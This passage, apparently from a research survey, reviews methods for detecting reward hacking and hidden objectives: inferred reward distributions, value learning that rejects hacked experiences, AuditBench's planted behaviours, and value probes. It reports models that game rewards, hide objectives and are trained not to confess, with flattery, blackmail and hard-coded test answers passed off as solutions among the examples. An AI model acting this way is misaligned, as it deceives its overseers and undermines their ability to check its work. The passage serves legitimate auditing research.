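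The known hacks provide the independent measure that the reward lacks. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method's use against hacks nobody has anticipated. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), by much of the same team, trains one policy to search for weaknesses in a reward model and an auditor to recognize the resulting responses from the reward model's internal activations. The search could provide examples of new hacks, but only of kinds it can find. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) monitors the policy's own activations and reports that, on a single benchmark, signs of hacking often appear there before they appear in the final output.

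### Admitting uncertainty about the reward

IR³ produces one reward, although others may fit nearly as well. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) instead infers a probability distribution over rewards. It also treats a response as one action and uses no value head. Its reward is a weighted sum of features taken from a language model. The method starts with a broad distribution over the weights and updates it using pairs of responses, one from a trained model and one from its baseline, assuming that the trained model's response usually has the higher reward.

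The method was tested on models trained to avoid toxic text, with continuations of about 20 tokens. The data was split into five rounds, each starting from the previous round's result. The distribution narrowed at every round, and its predictions improved. Its uncertainty about a response also rose as the response became less like the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. An auditor can use this uncertainty as a warning, which a single residual does not provide.

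A narrow distribution can still be wrong, because the calculation measures uncertainty only among weighted sums of the chosen features. The distribution can concentrate on the best of these sums even if the real objective is not one of them, and collecting more data narrows it either way.

When Bou and colleagues trained a baseline model on the reward from the first round, it learned to write repetitive or broken text that contained few toxic words. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, without producing this kind of text. The first reward could distinguish many existing responses but was not good enough to guide training. An auditor who tests an inferred reward only on existing responses could therefore miss serious errors in it.

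### Using values learned before the hack

A value head trained alongside a hacking policy learns to predict the rewards from hacking, but one trained before the hacking began may still assign the hack a low value. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses this idea during training, before the hack becomes established.

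Their method starts with experience that contains no hacking, from which the program learns a reward model R and an action-value function Q. When a new experience arrives with a surprising reward, the program makes two copies of itself. It trains one copy with the new experience and the other without it, for the same number of steps. It then estimates what each resulting policy would earn over n steps, using values from before this trial training:

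Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ,aₙ), with t running from 0 to n − 1.

If the copy that learned from the new experience scores lower, the program discards that experience.

In one test, a character earns points by moving a box upward, but a cell at the bottom gives a false reward of 5, and the best way to keep collecting that reward involves moving the box down. An ordinary learner exploits the false reward. The modified learner predicts that learning from the new experience would lead it to move the box up less, rates that outcome as worse under its current values, and rejects the experience. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the method performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward.

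Another experiment compared the policy before and after a single update, but this did not reliably prevent hacking. The policy changes only once the critic gives the new behavior a higher value, and by then the reward model also scores it higher. This is direct evidence of the problem a soft Bellman check would face after training, when the value head has had much longer to adapt.

The method depends heavily on the clean starting data, and without any it did no better than the ordinary learner. In the box task, 300 training steps on clean data were enough, but creating that data required a version of the task without the false reward. In a task where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the program also needed an accurate simulation of which tomatoes were really watered. If the reward is wrong from the beginning, the program will learn to assign a high value to the wrong behavior and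 won't reject it later.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimated returns are within ε of the true ones, accepting an experience can lower the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. The bound is weak unless the value function is accurate. With γ = 0.99, n = 50, and errors of up to 0.01 in R and 1 in Q, ε can be as large as 39.5 × 0.01 + 0.605 × 1 = 1.00, so the method might accept an experience that lowers the true return by as much as 2.

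An auditor could try something similar by keeping an old copy of a language model's value head. But the copy would predict the old policy's returns, and it might be inaccurate on text that only the new policy produces. The tests of this method used small networks trained for simulated tasks, not language models.

### Audits of models with planted objectives

The most direct way to compare auditing tools is to hide an objective in a model and ask others to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of four teams found the hidden objective in a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues. AuditBench turns such exercises into a repeatable test. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors and further training not to confess. The behaviors include flattery, a bias toward Russia's interests, and passing off hard-coded test answers as complete solutions.

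An AI agent investigates each model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right. The agent can always chat with the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues measured how adding one more tool changed its success rate.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of a conversation, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
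| Forcing the first words of the answer, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

None of the tools in AuditBench used a value function or an implied reward. The three best work by producing varied inputs, and without the second model's prompts they were no better than ordinary chat. Having the model with favoritism toward Anthropic researchers write the user's side of the conversation exposed that behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. Tools that read or changed internal activations did not help with this behavior.

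Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the models they trained on documents describing a behavior were easier to audit than those they trained on example conversations. When the conversation-trained models also received the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Kocher and colleagues' results come from a model trained partly on documents, so log-ratios may reveal less in a harder case.

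The agent sometimes failed even when a tool gave it accurate information. In the model that hard-coded test answers, one tool identified features related to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and missed the behavior. Even with a correct soft Bellman residual, an agent would still have to infer the goal from a list of tokens with unexplained reward.

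AuditBench is also a poor test of the soft Bellman check. It planted the behaviors by training models to imitate text, so there was no reinforcement learning reward for the behavior, and no critic or β from which to calculate an implied reward. A test with a known answer would require planting an objective through reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and keeping the critic.

Internal features can precisely identify a planted objective when the auditor already knows which inputs bring it out. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes three objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, planted in two models. The method ranked the right feature first in all six runs. But it ranked features by comparing inputs that triggered the objective with inputs that didn't, and finding the triggering inputs is the hardest part of finding a conditional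 goal.

One auditing method does use a learned value function, and it uses it to search for such inputs. Jao and Lampinen (2026), in *Value Probes*, treat the auditor's messages as actions and the model under audit as the environment. The reward is a judge's score for how strongly the model shows a behavior that the auditor has named, such as flattery or blackmail. They calculate the value of each point in past conversations as

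V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × (average or maximum V over the continuations tried).

They then train a linear probe to predict this value from the audited model's activations. During an audit, the probe scores eight possible continuations at each turn, and the search keeps the best four. Across 18 behaviors and three sizes of the Gemma 3 model, this raised the highest score by roughly 50% compared with a standard Petri audit with the same number of tokens. Keeping four random continuations also beat Petri, so part of the gain came from exploring several conversations at once.

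The probe estimates how close a conversation is to producing a behavior that the auditor already suspects. It doesn't reveal what the model values or identify behaviors that nobody has named. It could still help a soft Bellman audit find states where a suspected goal becomes active, which random prompts would rarely reach. Small residuals in those states would be weaker evidence if someone had reason to hide an objective, because training can produce policies whose probabilities mislead reward inference.
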